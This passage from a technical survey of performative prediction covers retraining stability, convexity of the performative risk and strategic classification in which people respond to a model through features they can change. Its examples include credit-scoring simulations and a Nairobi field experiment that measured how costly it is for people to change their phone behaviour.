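Farina and Perdomo obtain their stable mixtures from no-regret online learning algorithms, without any continuity assumption on D. Such an algorithm picks a model in each round. Its regret is the difference between its total loss over T rounds and that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and this difference grows more slowly than T. The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, even one that an adversary chooses after seeing each model, so it also holds when the population reacts to the models.

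In each of T rounds, the learner deploys a model θₜ, observes a data point from D(θₜ) and updates the model. Afterwards, it draws one of the T models at random for each prediction. Farina and Perdomo show that, on the data this mixture induces, no fixed model's expected loss is lower than the mixture's by more than the regret divided by T. The regret bound applies to losses on the sampled data points, while stability is defined using expected losses, but the difference between the two has mean zero in every round.

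They apply this to the squared-loss example in which y drops from 1 to 0 when θ reaches 1/2, so retraining on only the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all the data so far, starting from 0, gives 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. No single model is stable, but about half of the deployments produce each outcome, so 1/2 is the best single prediction for the pooled data.

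Perdomo's earlier result on randomised stable models required static features and yes-or-no outcomes, but the new proof requires neither. The new theorem also makes no sensitivity assumption, so if a randomised model is acceptable, there is no need to restrict that assumption to the performative variables.

The loss must still be convex in θ, but only on average over the data each model induces. Farina and Perdomo's later paper gives a counterexample without convexity, using the loss 1 − (z − θ)², where z equals the deployed θ and θ lies between 0 and 1. For every mixture of models, some fixed model has a loss at least 1/4 lower. Average convexity is enough because the paper's existence proof uses the loss only through its average on the data each model induces. The proof therefore covers Lee and Zrnic's loss, which is non-convex for half of the data.

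The split matters more when the bank wants a single model. Under a mixture, two identical applicants may receive different predictions because the bank drew different models for them. The later paper proves that the mean of a suitable mixture is stable if βε ≤ γ. The proof uses the assumptions about the data only to bound the gradient gap, so E[β(z_s)ε(z_s)] ≤ γ is sufficient. In the regression example, the bank can't use the worst-case ratio of 6/5 to justify replacing the mixture by its mean, but it can use the averaged ratios of 4/5 and 1. The theorem can cover the ratio of 1 because it also requires bounded parameters. If θ can't exceed 10, retraining in the second row increases θ until it reaches 10, which is a stable point.

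The refined ratio also affects how many deployments are needed. With a ratio of 4/5, retraining reduces the distance to the stable model a hundredfold in 21 rounds, regardless of the number of parameters d. With a ratio of 0.99, it may need 459 rounds. The method in Farina and Perdomo's later paper uses each deployment to cut away part of the remaining parameter space, then computes the mixture's weights without further deployments. To come within τ of stability, it needs about d·log(1/τ) deployments, up to logarithmic factors. That number grows with d but doesn't depend on how close the ratio is to 1. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, for small τ, no method can do much better in the worst case.

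### The complexity results

A static part doesn't remove the PPAD-hardness that sets in above a ratio of 1, and Anagnostides and colleagues' construction explains why. They take the loss ½‖θ‖² − θᵀz and let the data be a single point z = g(θ). The best model for a point z is z itself, so retraining turns θ into g(θ). Now let T be any Lipschitz function from the parameter set to itself, and set

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

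A model is stable exactly when T(θ) = θ. Finding a stable model therefore solves an arbitrary fixed-point problem, even when a small λ keeps the sensitivity only slightly above 1. But a smaller λ means that one must find the stable model more precisely, so just above 1 the problem is hard only at high precision. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for lower precision. They also prove that any method that learns about the problem only by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

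Every variable in these instances responds, so E[β(z_s)ε(z_s)] is βε, and the hardness result also applies to the refined ratio. Adding static variables that the loss ignores would change neither the ratio nor the difficulty. Separating the variables therefore leaves the threshold at 1, but it can show that a particular problem lies below it. With worst-case constants, the regression in which everyone responds with strength 2 has a ratio of 6/5, in the range where hard instances exist. Its averaged ratio, however, is 4/5, and plain retraining solves it.

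## When is the performative risk convex if only part of the data moves?

Retraining leads at best to a stable model, which can be a poor one. To find the optimal model, the bank has to minimise the performative risk PR(θ) itself, which is much easier if PR is convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so small downhill steps lead to the optimum. The bank can measure PR(θ) only by deploying θ, but Miller and colleagues point out that if PR is convex, such measurements are enough to find the optimum in polynomial time under weak regularity conditions.

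Without convexity, the guarantees are weaker. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) compares seven methods for minimising PR, and only two guarantee nearly optimal risk. One requires PR to be strongly convex, and the other assumes that the minimisation problem can be solved once the response has been modelled. The remaining five guarantee only a model where the gradient of PR is close to zero, which in general could be a poor local minimum or even a maximum. In strategic classification, finding the best classifier is NP-hard. Even finding a classifier that no change to a single label would improve is hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that this problem is among the hardest in PLS, a class of local search problems for which no efficient general algorithm is known.

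### Why a convex loss is not enough

An average of convex losses over fixed data is convex. The performative risk PR(θ) is also an average of losses, but the weights on the data points change with θ. The decoupled risk DPR(θ, φ) is the average loss of model φ on the data that θ induces, and it is convex in φ when the loss is convex. But PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ), so both arguments change together, and convexity in φ alone does not guarantee that PR is convex.

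Even convexity in each argument separately would not be enough to make the performative risk convex. The function −ab is linear, and therefore convex, in each argument when the other is fixed, but setting a = b gives −a², which is concave.

For a model with one parameter, the second derivative of PR is A + 2C + B, where

- A is the curvature of DPR in φ, with the data held fixed,
- B is its curvature in θ, with the evaluated model held fixed,
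- C is the mixed derivative, which measures how fast the average gradient of the loss changes as the data respond.

Strong convexity of the loss gives A ≥ γ. The gradient-gap bound from the retraining proof keeps C between −εβ and εβ. Neither constrains B, so we need a further assumption.

### Mixture dominance

Miller and colleagues call this assumption mixture dominance. It requires that, for all models θ, θ′ and φ and every α between 0 and 1,

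DPR(αθ + (1 − α)θ′, φ) ≤ α · DPR(θ, φ) + (1 − α) · DPR(θ′, φ).

Suppose the bank pools data from θ and θ′ in proportions α and 1 − α. Any fixed model φ must do at least as well on data from the in-between model αθ + (1 − α)θ′ as on the pooled data. This makes DPR convex in its first argument, so B ≥ 0.

In the biased coin example, the chance of heads is linear in θ for each value of X, so the pooled flips have the same distribution as flips from the in-between model. The condition therefore holds with equality for every loss.

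The condition can fail when the response is curved. Suppose y = θ² and the loss is ½(y − φ)². The models θ = −1 and θ = 1 both produce y = 1, so the loss at φ = 1 is zero for both. But the model halfway between them, θ = 0, produces y = 0, so the loss at φ = 1 is ½.

The most common distribution maps that satisfy mixture dominance are location-scale families, in which

z = (Σ₀ + Σ(θ))z₀ + μ₀ + μθ.

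Here z₀ is a draw from a fixed distribution with mean zero, and the matrix Σ(θ) is linear in θ. The model can shift the data through μθ and stretch them through Σ(θ). If it only shifts them, the map is a location family. Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation is one, because applicants shift their features by a multiple of θ.

These families satisfy mixture dominance if the loss is convex in the data (and, for the stretching part, if Σ₀ + Σ(θ) is always invertible). To see why, take a location family with one parameter and pool equal amounts of data from θ = 0 and θ = 2. The pooled data has the same distribution as data from θ = 1 with each point moved by +μ or −μ on a fair coin toss. These moves average to zero, so they only spread the data out, which can't lower the average of a convex loss.

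With the split, this argument applies within each group of points that share a value of z_s, so the loss must be convex in z_p but can have any shape in z_s. The split also covers more kinds of response. For example, if y shifts by a(x)θ, the outcomes at each x form a location family for any function a.

### The threshold at γ/(2β)

Theorem 3.1 of Miller and colleagues states that if the loss is γ-strongly convex in θ and β-smooth in the data, the map is ε-sensitive, and mixture dominance holds, then PR has curvature at least

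γ − 2εβ.

If this number is positive, PR is strongly convex. If it is negative, adding a quadratic penalty with curvature equal to its absolute value makes the objective convex but changes which model is optimal.

The proof compares PR at two models, θ and θ′. We write ∇₁ for the gradient of DPR with respect to the model that induces the data and ∇₂ for the gradient with respect to the model being evaluated.

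1. By mixture dominance, DPR(·, θ) lies above its tangent at θ:
DPR(θ′, θ) ≥ DPR(θ, θ) + ∇₁DPR(θ, θ)ᵀ(θ′ − θ).
2. By strong convexity of the loss on the data from θ′:
DPR(θ′, θ′) ≥ DPR(θ′, θ) + ∇₂DPR(θ′, θ)ᵀ(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².
3. By the gradient-gap bound, replacing ∇₂DPR(θ′, θ) with ∇₂DPR(θ, θ) in step 2 costs at most εβ‖θ′ − θ‖².

The gradient of PR at θ is the sum of ∇₁ and ∇₂ at (θ, θ), so combining the three steps gives

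PR(θ′) ≥ PR(θ) + ∇PR(θ)ᵀ(θ′ − θ) + ½(γ − 2εβ)‖θ′ − θ‖².

For the coin, γ = β = 2 and ε = 0.2, so the bound is 1.2. The coin's performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², whose second derivative is also 1.2.

Convexity thus requires ε ≤ γ/(2β), while retraining needs only ε < γ/β to converge. The factor of 2 arises because the mixed derivative C appears twice in the curvature of the performative risk.

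Separating the variables changes step 3 in the same way it changed the retraining proof, and the bound becomes γ − 2E[β(z_s)ε(z_s)]. When a fixed share α of the data never responds, this agrees with Lee and Zrnic's result, γ − 2(1 − α)εβ. For example, with γ = 1 and εβ = 0.8, the bound is −0.6 if everyone responds and 0.04 if 40% of people don't respond.

No better bound is possible from γ, β and ε alone. In Miller and colleagues' point-mass example, where z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², the performative risk has curvature exactly γ − 2εβ. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.8 and θ between −10 and 10, the risk is −0.3θ², so the best models are −10 and 10. Retraining from θ = 10 multiplies θ by 0.8 each round, which raises the risk from −30 to −19.2 and then towards 0, the maximum. Perdomo and colleagues' bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is also uninformative here, because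 it equals 16 and no model is more than 10 away from the stable one.

### Strong convexity in the data

In the point-mass example, the loss is linear in z, so B is zero. If the loss curves upward in the data, B is positive and can offset the mixed term. Let γ_z be the strong convexity constant of the loss in z. Theorem 3.3 of Miller and colleagues states that for a location-scale family, the curvature of PR is at least the larger of

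γ − β²/γ_z and γ − 2εβ + γ_z(σ_μ² + σ_Σ²).

Here σ_μ is the smallest distance that a unit change in θ can shift the data, and σ_Σ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that a unit change in θ can move the data by stretching it.

The proof improves only step 1. Moving the data now adds at least γ_z/2 times the average squared distance moved. If there is one parameter and a unit change in θ moves every data point by s, the curvature of PR is at least

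γ − 2βs + γ_z s².

As s grows, this expression falls until s = β/γ_z and then rises. Its minimum, γ − β²/γ_z, is therefore a lower bound however strongly the data respond.

The stable and optimal models can be far apart even when the performative risk is convex. Miller and colleagues give an example in which z is normal with a fixed mean m and standard deviation εθ, and the loss is ½(z − θ)². Theorem 3.3 gives curvature of at least (1 − ε)², which is never negative, so the performative risk is convex. The stable model is m for every ε, because retraining fits only the mean. The optimal model is m/(1 + ε²), because a smaller θ makes the data less noisy. With m = 10 and ε = 3, the stable model is 10 and has a risk of 450, while the optimal model is 1 and has a risk of 45.

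PR also stays convex if one adds a penalty that is convex in the data and doesn't depend directly on θ. A bank could use such a penalty to keep the default rate close to a target. The penalty wouldn't affect retraining, since it is the same for every model when the data is fixed. With the split, the penalty needs to be convex only in z_p, and a penalty on z_s alone doesn't affect which model is best.

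### Squared loss when only the outcome moves

The split matters for the squared loss ½(y − θᵀx)², which is convex but not strongly convex in x and y together. With a single feature, raising x by 1 and y by θ leaves the error unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. γ_z is therefore zero when taken over the whole data point, and Theorem 3.3 gives no more than Theorem 3.1.

The loss has second derivative 1 in y for every x and θ. If x is static and only y responds, then γ_z = 1 and Theorem 3.3 applies in full. Miller and colleagues give this case as the reason for their tighter bound.

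In the regression where x is 1 or 3 and y responds by a(x)θ, the prediction error is g(x) + (a(x) − x)θ plus noise. The curvature of PR is therefore exactly E[(a(x) − x)²]. Expanding the square gives

E[x²] − 2E[x·a(x)] + E[a(x)²].

If a(x) is never negative, this is γ − 2E[βε] + γ_z·E[a²], the averaged form of the bound in Theorem 3.3.

| a(1) | a(3) | γ − 2E[βε] | γ − 2E[βε] + γ_z·E[a²] | Actual curvature |
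|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | −2 | −7 | 13 | 25 |

Theorem 3.1 doesn't certify convexity in any of these cases, even with averaging. Adding the curvature in y certifies convexity in all four and gives the exact value in three. In the last case the value it gives is too low, because ε(x) measures the size of each group's response but not its direction.

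When a(x) = 2 and g(x) = x, PR is lowest at θ = 1, where it equals 2 (leaving out the noise). Retraining from θ = 0 reaches this model after one round, then moves on towards the stable model θ = 5, where the risk is 10. When a(x) = x, the response cancels every change in the prediction, so PR is the same for all models.

### The election forecast

In Miller and colleagues' election example, the features x, such as past polling averages, are static, and the vote margin is

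y = g(x) + μᵀθ + ξ,

where g is any function, μ is a fixed vector and ξ is noise with mean zero. The sensitivity is the length of μ. With either the squared loss or the absolute loss |y − xᵀθ|, the performative risk is convex for every g and every μ, however long.

The proof doesn't need either theorem. The forecast error is

y − xᵀθ = g(x) + ξ + (μ − x)ᵀθ,

which is linear in θ for each value of x and ξ. A convex function of a linear function is convex, so the loss is convex in θ even after one accounts for the response. The distribution of x and ξ is the same under every model, so averaging over them preserves convexity. If the forecast also changed the polls, the weights in this average would depend on θ and the argument would fail.

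With a single feature and squared loss, the curvature is

E[(μ − x)²] = Var(x) + (μ − E[x])².

The curvature of the performative risk is never below the variance of the static feature x, and it grows when the response is very strong. If x is 1 or 3 with equal chance and μ = 100, the curvature is 1 + 98² = 9,605, while the averaged form of Theorem 3.1 gives −395.

With several features, this direct argument proves more than Theorem 3.3. Suppose there are two independent features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Then γ = 1 and every x has length √2, so the bound in Theorem 3.3 is γ − β²/γ_z = 1 − 2 = −1. The σ_μ term adds nothing to the other bound, because changing θ at right angles to μ doesn't move the margin, which makes σ_μ zero. But the actual curvature is at least 1 in every direction. The direct argument also covers the absolute loss, to which neither theorem applies because its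 gradient jumps where the error is zero.

In this example, the margin shifts by the same amount in every contest. If voters instead responded to the forecast for their own contest, the shift might be b·xᵀθ for some number b. The error would still be linear in θ, and with one feature the curvature would be (1 − b)²E[x²].

### The exponential example

Miller and colleagues also apply Theorem 3.3 to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A feature x > 0 is static, and given x, the outcome y is θx times an exponential random variable with mean 1, where θ ≥ 0. With squared loss, every model is stable. The performative risk is ½θ²E[x²], so its curvature is E[x²] and the best model is θ = 0. (The paper leaves out the factor ½.)

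We can certify convexity by averaging over the static feature and using γ = E[x²], β = E[x] and γ_z = 1. The bound γ − β²/γ_z is then E[x²] − (E[x])², the variance of x, which can't be negative.

The conclusion that PR is convex is correct, but this calculation doesn't establish it. As with the retraining condition, one can't average β(x) separately when the response grows with x. Here a unit change in θ moves the mean of y by x, so both β(x) and ε(x) equal x. Applying the bound within each group before averaging gives

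γ − E[β(x)²]/γ_z = E[x²] − E[x²] = 0.

A simpler case also shows that the variance can't be a valid lower bound. If y equals θx exactly, γ, β(x), ε(x) and γ_z are the same as before. But every model predicts perfectly, so PR is zero everywhere and has no curvature, even if x varies.

A curvature bound of zero still proves that PR is convex, but the bound that includes the strength of the response is tighter. A unit change in θ moves y by x times the exponential variable, whose mean square is 2, so the average squared movement is 2E[x²]. The bound is then E[x²] − 2E[x²] + 2E[x²] = E[x²], which is the exact curvature.

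### When features move instead

The split doesn't provide this extra curvature when the features are strategic. In the credit-scoring simulation, applicants change some of their features, the label y is static, and the bank uses logistic regression. Miller and colleagues note that the logistic loss isn't strongly convex in the features, so they can certify convexity only for ε ≤ γ/(2β).

Considering only the features that respond doesn't solve the problem. A feature x affects the loss only through the product θx, so the second derivative of the logistic loss in x is θ²p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is zero at θ = 0 and close to zero for confident predictions, so no positive γ_z works for every model. No positive γ_z works for the squared loss either, because its second derivative in x is θ². Averaging over the static variables can still reduce E[βε], but there is no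 γ_z term to add.

PR can still be convex when neither theorem certifies it, because both assume the worst about the direction of the response. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a seller who sets a price θ and faces demand z = u − πθ, where u is the random demand at a price of zero. The loss is minus the revenue, −zθ, so the performative risk is −E[u]θ + πθ². Its curvature is 2π, which is positive whenever demand falls as the price rises, however steeply. For this case, Theorem 3.1 guarantees only that the curvature is at least −2π. If demand rose with the price, even slightly, PR would be non-convex. Retraining fails in the falling-demand case because it treats demand as fixed and so keeps raising the price.

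*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* proves a similar result for classification. Suppose that the class proportions are fixed, people in the favoured class don't change their features, and people in the other class shift theirs from u to u + Πθ, where Π is a matrix. A linear classifier gives the second group the score

(u + Πθ)ᵀθ = uᵀθ + θᵀΠθ.

If Π is positive semidefinite, meaning that θᵀΠθ is never negative, this score is convex in θ. For people in the unfavoured class, the logistic loss is convex and increases with the score, so the loss is also convex in θ. PR is therefore convex however strong the response. The same holds for the hinge loss. Under this condition, the response raises the scores of people who should have low ones, which makes classification harder.

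The paper also states the result for the squared loss, but that proof has a gap because it squares a convex function that can be negative, and such a square need not be convex. Suppose there is one feature, Π = 1, and u is 10 for everyone in the unfavoured class and 0 for everyone in the favoured class. The target score for the unfavoured class is −1, so its squared loss is (θ² + 10θ + 1)², whose second derivative is −96 at θ = −5. The favoured class's loss does not depend on θ, so PR is not convex.

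In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), Dong, Roth and colleagues had already proved convexity for the logistic and hinge losses by modelling individual behaviour. In their model, spammers edit their emails to get past a filter and legitimate senders don't. Each spammer maximises the email's score minus the cost of editing. The filter's loss stays convex if the cost depends only on the change made and meets certain conditions, as squared distance does.

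Both results depend on who responds. Suppose there is one feature u, everyone shifts it by πθ with π > 0, and a share ρ of people belong to the favoured class. With logistic loss, the curvature of PR at θ = 0 is

E[u²]/4 + (1 − 2ρ)π.

If E[u²] = 1 and 80% of people are in the favoured class, the curvature at θ = 0 is 0.25 − 0.6π, which is negative once π exceeds about 0.42. The shift makes people in the favoured class easier to classify, which contributes negative curvature there. If only the unfavoured class responded, the curvature would be 0.25 + 0.2π, which is positive for every π.

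## What happens when people can change only some of their features?

A loan applicant can close a credit line before applying but can't change their age. Strategic classification treats this as a game in which the bank deploys a model and each applicant then decides how to change their features, weighing the benefit of a better prediction against the cost of the change. By convention the label y stays the same, so the static part of the data is y and the features that nobody can change.

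Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the bank's best first move is the performatively optimal model. A bank that retrains, by contrast, treats the applicants' latest features as given.

### Deriving the response

Suppose a higher score θᵀx means a higher predicted risk of default. An applicant with features x chooses x′ to maximise

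−θᵀx′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

The first term is the benefit of a low score, and the second is a cost that grows with the square of the change. A larger ε makes changes cheaper. Only the strategic features x_S can move, so we set the derivative with respect to those features to zero. This gives −θ_S − (x_S′ − x_S)/ε = 0, or

x_S′ = x_S − εθ_S.

If the coefficient on credit lines is 0.4 and ε = 0.5, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.2.

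The coefficients of the static features have dropped out because those features don't affect people's choices. Age, for example, adds the same amount to an applicant's score whatever they do about their credit lines. Two models that differ only in their weight on age therefore induce the same data distribution. In general, changing the model from θ to θ′ shifts the distribution by at most ε‖θ_S − θ_S′‖.

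The next model therefore depends on the last one only through θ_S, the weights on the strategic features. If three of ten features are strategic, then once their three weights stop changing, the other seven stop changing a round later. The static features still affect the strategic weights in each fit, since a bank that can predict default well from age may put less weight on credit lines.

This depends on the benefit being linear in the score. If applicants care only about getting below a cutoff, they will change a feature only when the cutoff is within reach, which depends on their whole score. Raising the weight on age would then change who closes credit lines, even though applicants can't change their age.

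### The credit-scoring simulator

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a public credit dataset from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, using the formula above to simulate people's responses. They used data on 18,357 real people, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and scaled the 10 features to mean zero and variance one. Three features are strategic: the utilization of credit lines, the number of open credit lines and the number of real-estate loans. The bank fits a logistic regression with the penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖², where γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054.

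Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. In a version with only two features, both strategic, the stable model was close to the optimal one for a small ε, while the models oscillated for a large ε. Perdomo and colleagues also tried repeated gradient descent, which takes one small step towards the best model each round instead of refitting completely. It also converged for small ε and diverged for large ε, but more slowly.

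The theory predicted much less convergence than this. Perdomo and colleagues put β at 2 or more, so the condition ε < γ/β requires ε to be below about 0.027. Of the values they tried, only ε = 0.01 met this condition, and none met the corresponding condition for gradient descent.

Averaging over people, as the split allows, explains little of this gap, but it does repair the calculation of β. The gradient for one person is (p − y)x + γθ, where p is the predicted probability of default. When that person's strategic features move, x changes and so does p. The constant 2 accounts for the first effect only. With both, the gradient changes at a rate of up to

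1 + ‖θ_S‖·‖x‖/4.

The length of x includes the static features, so its average is again easier to bound than its worst case. Since the ten features have variance one, the average length of x before anyone responds is at most √10, and the average rate is at most about 1 + 0.8‖θ_S‖. For a response this small, if ‖θ_S‖ is 1, the averaged condition allows ε up to about 0.03, which is roughly the same limit as before but with a sound justification.

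A larger part of the explanation is probably that the bound does not depend on the direction of the response. In the simulator, every applicant shifts by the same vector, so applicants remain as easy to tell apart as before. If the bank's model had an unpenalized intercept, refitting on the shifted data would return the same coefficients, with an intercept that cancels the shift. Retraining would settle after two rounds for any ε, and the stable model would also be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues' objective has no such intercept, so the coefficients have to absorb the shift, and at large ε they overshoot.

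The simulator has since become a standard test. Miller and colleagues, for example, use it to test a method that first estimates how people respond and then optimises. But the simulator's divergence at large ε comes partly from the bank's model, so it doesn't show what strong gaming does in general.

### When people respond to predictions

Applicants in the simulator react to the model's coefficients. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) argue that people usually react to what a model predicts about them. The difference matters for neural networks because very different parameters can give the same predictions, and the loss is not convex in the parameters. The squared loss is still strongly convex in the prediction, and their theorem relies on this property.

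In return, they need a stricter assumption about the response. They measure it with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability density, instead of the Wasserstein distance. The χ² divergence is infinite if people move to feature values that nobody had before. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the uniform shift in the original simulator, which moves a finite set of points to new positions. The stricter distance is necessary, as Mofakhami and colleagues show with a case in which the response is arbitrarily weak in Wasserstein distance but retraining still alternates between two models forever.

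Their own response model is called Resample-if-Rejected. Predictions lie between 0 and 1 − δ, and the bank rejects an applicant with probability equal to the prediction plus δ. In the simulation, a rejected applicant keeps their static features and label but takes the strategic features of another person drawn at random. If the class of models contains every average of two of its members, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable predictions by at most (1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 when δ > 1/2. Neural networks don't form such a class. For networks that can approximate the ideal predictions closely, the factor doubles, so δ must exceed 2/3, and the guarantee is only that retraining ends up near the stable predictions. (Mofakhami and colleagues corrected this after publication. The original version gave 1/2 for networks too.)

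The experiment used the Kaggle credit data and a small two-layer network, with δ set to 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Retraining converged when δ was 0.7 or 0.9, as the theorem predicts, and it did so for networks of several sizes.

Setting δ = 0.7 means that the bank rejects every kind of applicant at least 70% of the time, so most people redraw their strategic features whichever model is in use. The model affects only the remaining 30 percentage points. The guarantee does apply to a non-convex model, but it covers a population whose behaviour depends rather little on the model.

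Age is still static, but its weight affects who gets rejected and therefore who redraws their credit lines, so the feedback no longer depends on θ_S alone. The theorem extends to the case where people redraw only their strategic features, if these are independent of the static ones, which is doubtful for credit lines and income. A redrawn feature carries no information about the person's label, so a model retrained on such data should rely on it less.

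### Should the bank drop the features that people can change?

If strategic features become less informative, the bank might leave them out. This would remove all of the feedback in this setting, and ordinary training would find the best model that uses only the remaining features. Whether the bank benefits depends on how informative the strategic features still are after people respond to the model.

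A shift that is the same for everyone destroys none of it. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* makes a similar observation about flexible classifiers, and for this reason concentrates on responses that differ between the classes. In its main model, whose performative risk is convex for the logistic and hinge losses at any strength of response, only the unfavoured class moves. (The paper extends the convexity result to a favoured class that moves too, but only if its members lower their own scores, which they have no reason to do.)

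Suppose that only the strategic features respond, with strength π. A person in the unfavoured class who started with features u gets the score

uᵀθ + π‖θ_S‖².

Because the second term makes classification harder, it works like a penalty on only the strategic coefficients. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* shows that the resulting risk equals the risk if an adversary could move each such person's strategic features by up to π‖θ_S‖ in the most damaging direction. When every feature responds with strength π, the paper also bounds the length of the optimal θ by a constant divided by π. A stronger response therefore requires smaller weights, though not necessarily zero.

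People also differ within a class. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) lets each person have their own costs of changing each feature. With a linear rule and quadratic costs, person i moves from x to x + Cᵢ⁻¹β, where β holds the rule's weights and Cᵢ is a matrix of that person's costs. (The sign is positive because people now want a high score.) If everyone has the same costs, everyone shifts by the same amount and the intercept absorbs the shift. The best weights are then the ones ordinary regression would give, even for a feature that is very easy to change. The loss of accuracy comes from people changing by different amounts for reasons unrelated to the outcome being predicted.

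One feature is enough to see the effect. Let y equal x plus noise, where x has variance 1, and let person i respond by mᵢβ, where mᵢ has variance 2 and is unrelated to x and y. With the best intercept, and leaving out the noise in y, the expected squared error is

(1 − β)² + 2β⁴.

| Policy | Weight β | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the feature | 0 | 1.00 |
| Anticipate the response | 0.50 | 0.375 |
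| Retrain until stable | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Ignore the response | 1 | 2.00 |

Ignoring how people respond is worse than dropping the feature, but halving its original weight is much better than either. Dropping the feature is never optimal in this example, however much people differ, because a small weight β reduces the error roughly in proportion to β, while the harm from gaming grows only as β⁴. Retraining comes close to the best weight here but overshoots it, because it doesn't account for the way a lower weight would also reduce the gaming.

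Retraining can do far worse than a rule that anticipates how people will respond. Björkegren and colleagues simulate three correlated features, where the most predictive is also the easiest to change, and make all changes ten times as hard for a random half of the people. Ordinary regression has a squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people respond. With retraining, the weight on the first feature alternates between high and low, and the error is still alternating between roughly 8,400 and 1,100 after a thousand rounds. A rule that anticipates the response lowers the first feature's weight from 3.01 to 0.29, raises the second's from 0.10 to 0.50, and has an error of about 7.

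A general-purpose penalty cannot replace knowing how hard each feature is to manipulate. LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, tends to discard the least predictive features first. In another of the paper's simulations, it therefore drops the feature that is hard to manipulate and keeps the easy one.

A bank may also have reason to give a strategic feature more weight. If the people who can easily change the feature are the ones the bank wants to find, the change helps identify them. Björkegren and colleagues note that their method tends to raise the weight in this case.

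### Measuring the costs in Kenya

Following these recommendations requires estimates of how hard each feature is to change. Björkegren and colleagues obtained some in a field experiment, first described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and built a smartphone app modelled on those of Kenya's digital lenders, which score borrowers by how they use their phones. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to the app's predictions instead.

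Each week the app gave every participant a randomly chosen payment rule. In some weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, which showed how people used their phones without incentives. In other weeks the app rewarded a single behaviour, for example with 12 Kenyan shillings per incoming call. Comparing behaviour in the two kinds of week gives an estimate of the cost of changing that behaviour. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list the estimates in an online appendix as values of c, where the cost is (c/2) × (change)².

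| Behaviour | Cost coefficient, in US cents per action squared | Extra actions per week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 1 |
| Outgoing call that goes unanswered | 1.91 | 0.5 |

The last column is 1/c, the response that the fitted model implies before adjusting for differences between people. Participants who described themselves as tech-savvy found it easier to change their behaviour, but much of the variation between people had no visible explanation, which is a reason to use smaller weights.

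The researchers then announced rewards for seeming to be a certain type of person, such as a high earner. Only some participants saw the formula. Sending more texts doesn't raise anyone's income, so the label was static by design. Disclosing the formula worsened the performance of standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 points), but worsened the performance of rules built with the measured costs by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The adjusted rules also classified people more accurately on average than LASSO did.

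Rough knowledge of the costs may be enough. Björkegren and colleagues also inferred costs from survey questions about hypothetical rewards. The survey got the order right, but it put the cost coefficient of a call at 1.4 times that of a text, whereas the experiment put it at about 14 times. For the rule that predicts income, the fitted model of behaviour implies a typical error after disclosure of $3.88 with LASSO, $3.64 with the survey's costs and $3.59 with the experiment's. Using the survey's costs therefore achieves about four fifths of the gain. These figures come from the model and not from payments in the field.

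The experiment gives a reason not to sort features into stable ones to keep and strategic ones to drop. Björkegren and colleagues object that such sorting treats a behaviour as either impossible or effortless to change, when most behaviours fall somewhere in between. The boundary between static and performative variables is therefore partly a matter of degree. The number of calls a person receives, for example, is not static, but it hardly changes when the model gives it a low enough weight.

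### A worst case over applicants

A bank may want to know how far off a prediction could be. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. It uses recent data to set the size of the set, and the guarantee fails if deploying the model then changes the data. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask how much data the bank needs for the guarantee to hold at the stable model.

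The answer depends on a sensitivity L, which, unlike ε, measures distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For L below 1, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of order 1/(1 − L)², which is about 11 at L = 0.7. It grows because feedback amplifies small errors. If the deployed model adds Lθ to the chance of default, two populations whose underlying default rates differ by 0.01 end up 0.01/(1 − L) apart at their stable models, or 0.033 at L = 0.7. The populations are as hard to tell apart as before, but confusing them now produces an error 3.3 times as large, and reducing the error by that factor takes 11 times the data. For L of 1 or more, no method can guarantee informative sets for every population with that sensitivity.

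For strategic classification, Mahrous and Di Pietro set L to the fastest rate at which any applicant's features respond to the model. A few very responsive applicants would then determine how much data the bank needs for everyone. The coverage guarantee doesn't require L to be the fastest rate, because it depends only on the total variation distance between whole distributions. When z_s is static, that distance equals the average of the distances within each group of applicants who share a value of z_s. If 40% of applicants never respond and the rest have a sensitivity of 0.7, the overall L is 0.42, and the factor is about 3 instead of 11.

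Mahrous and Di Pietro average this way in their lending example. A bank approves everyone whose credit score is above a cutoff, and receiving a loan changes an applicant's chance of default by λ. As with any cutoff, there is no finite sensitivity for individual applicants. But the scores are static and their density is at most B, so the overall L is λB.

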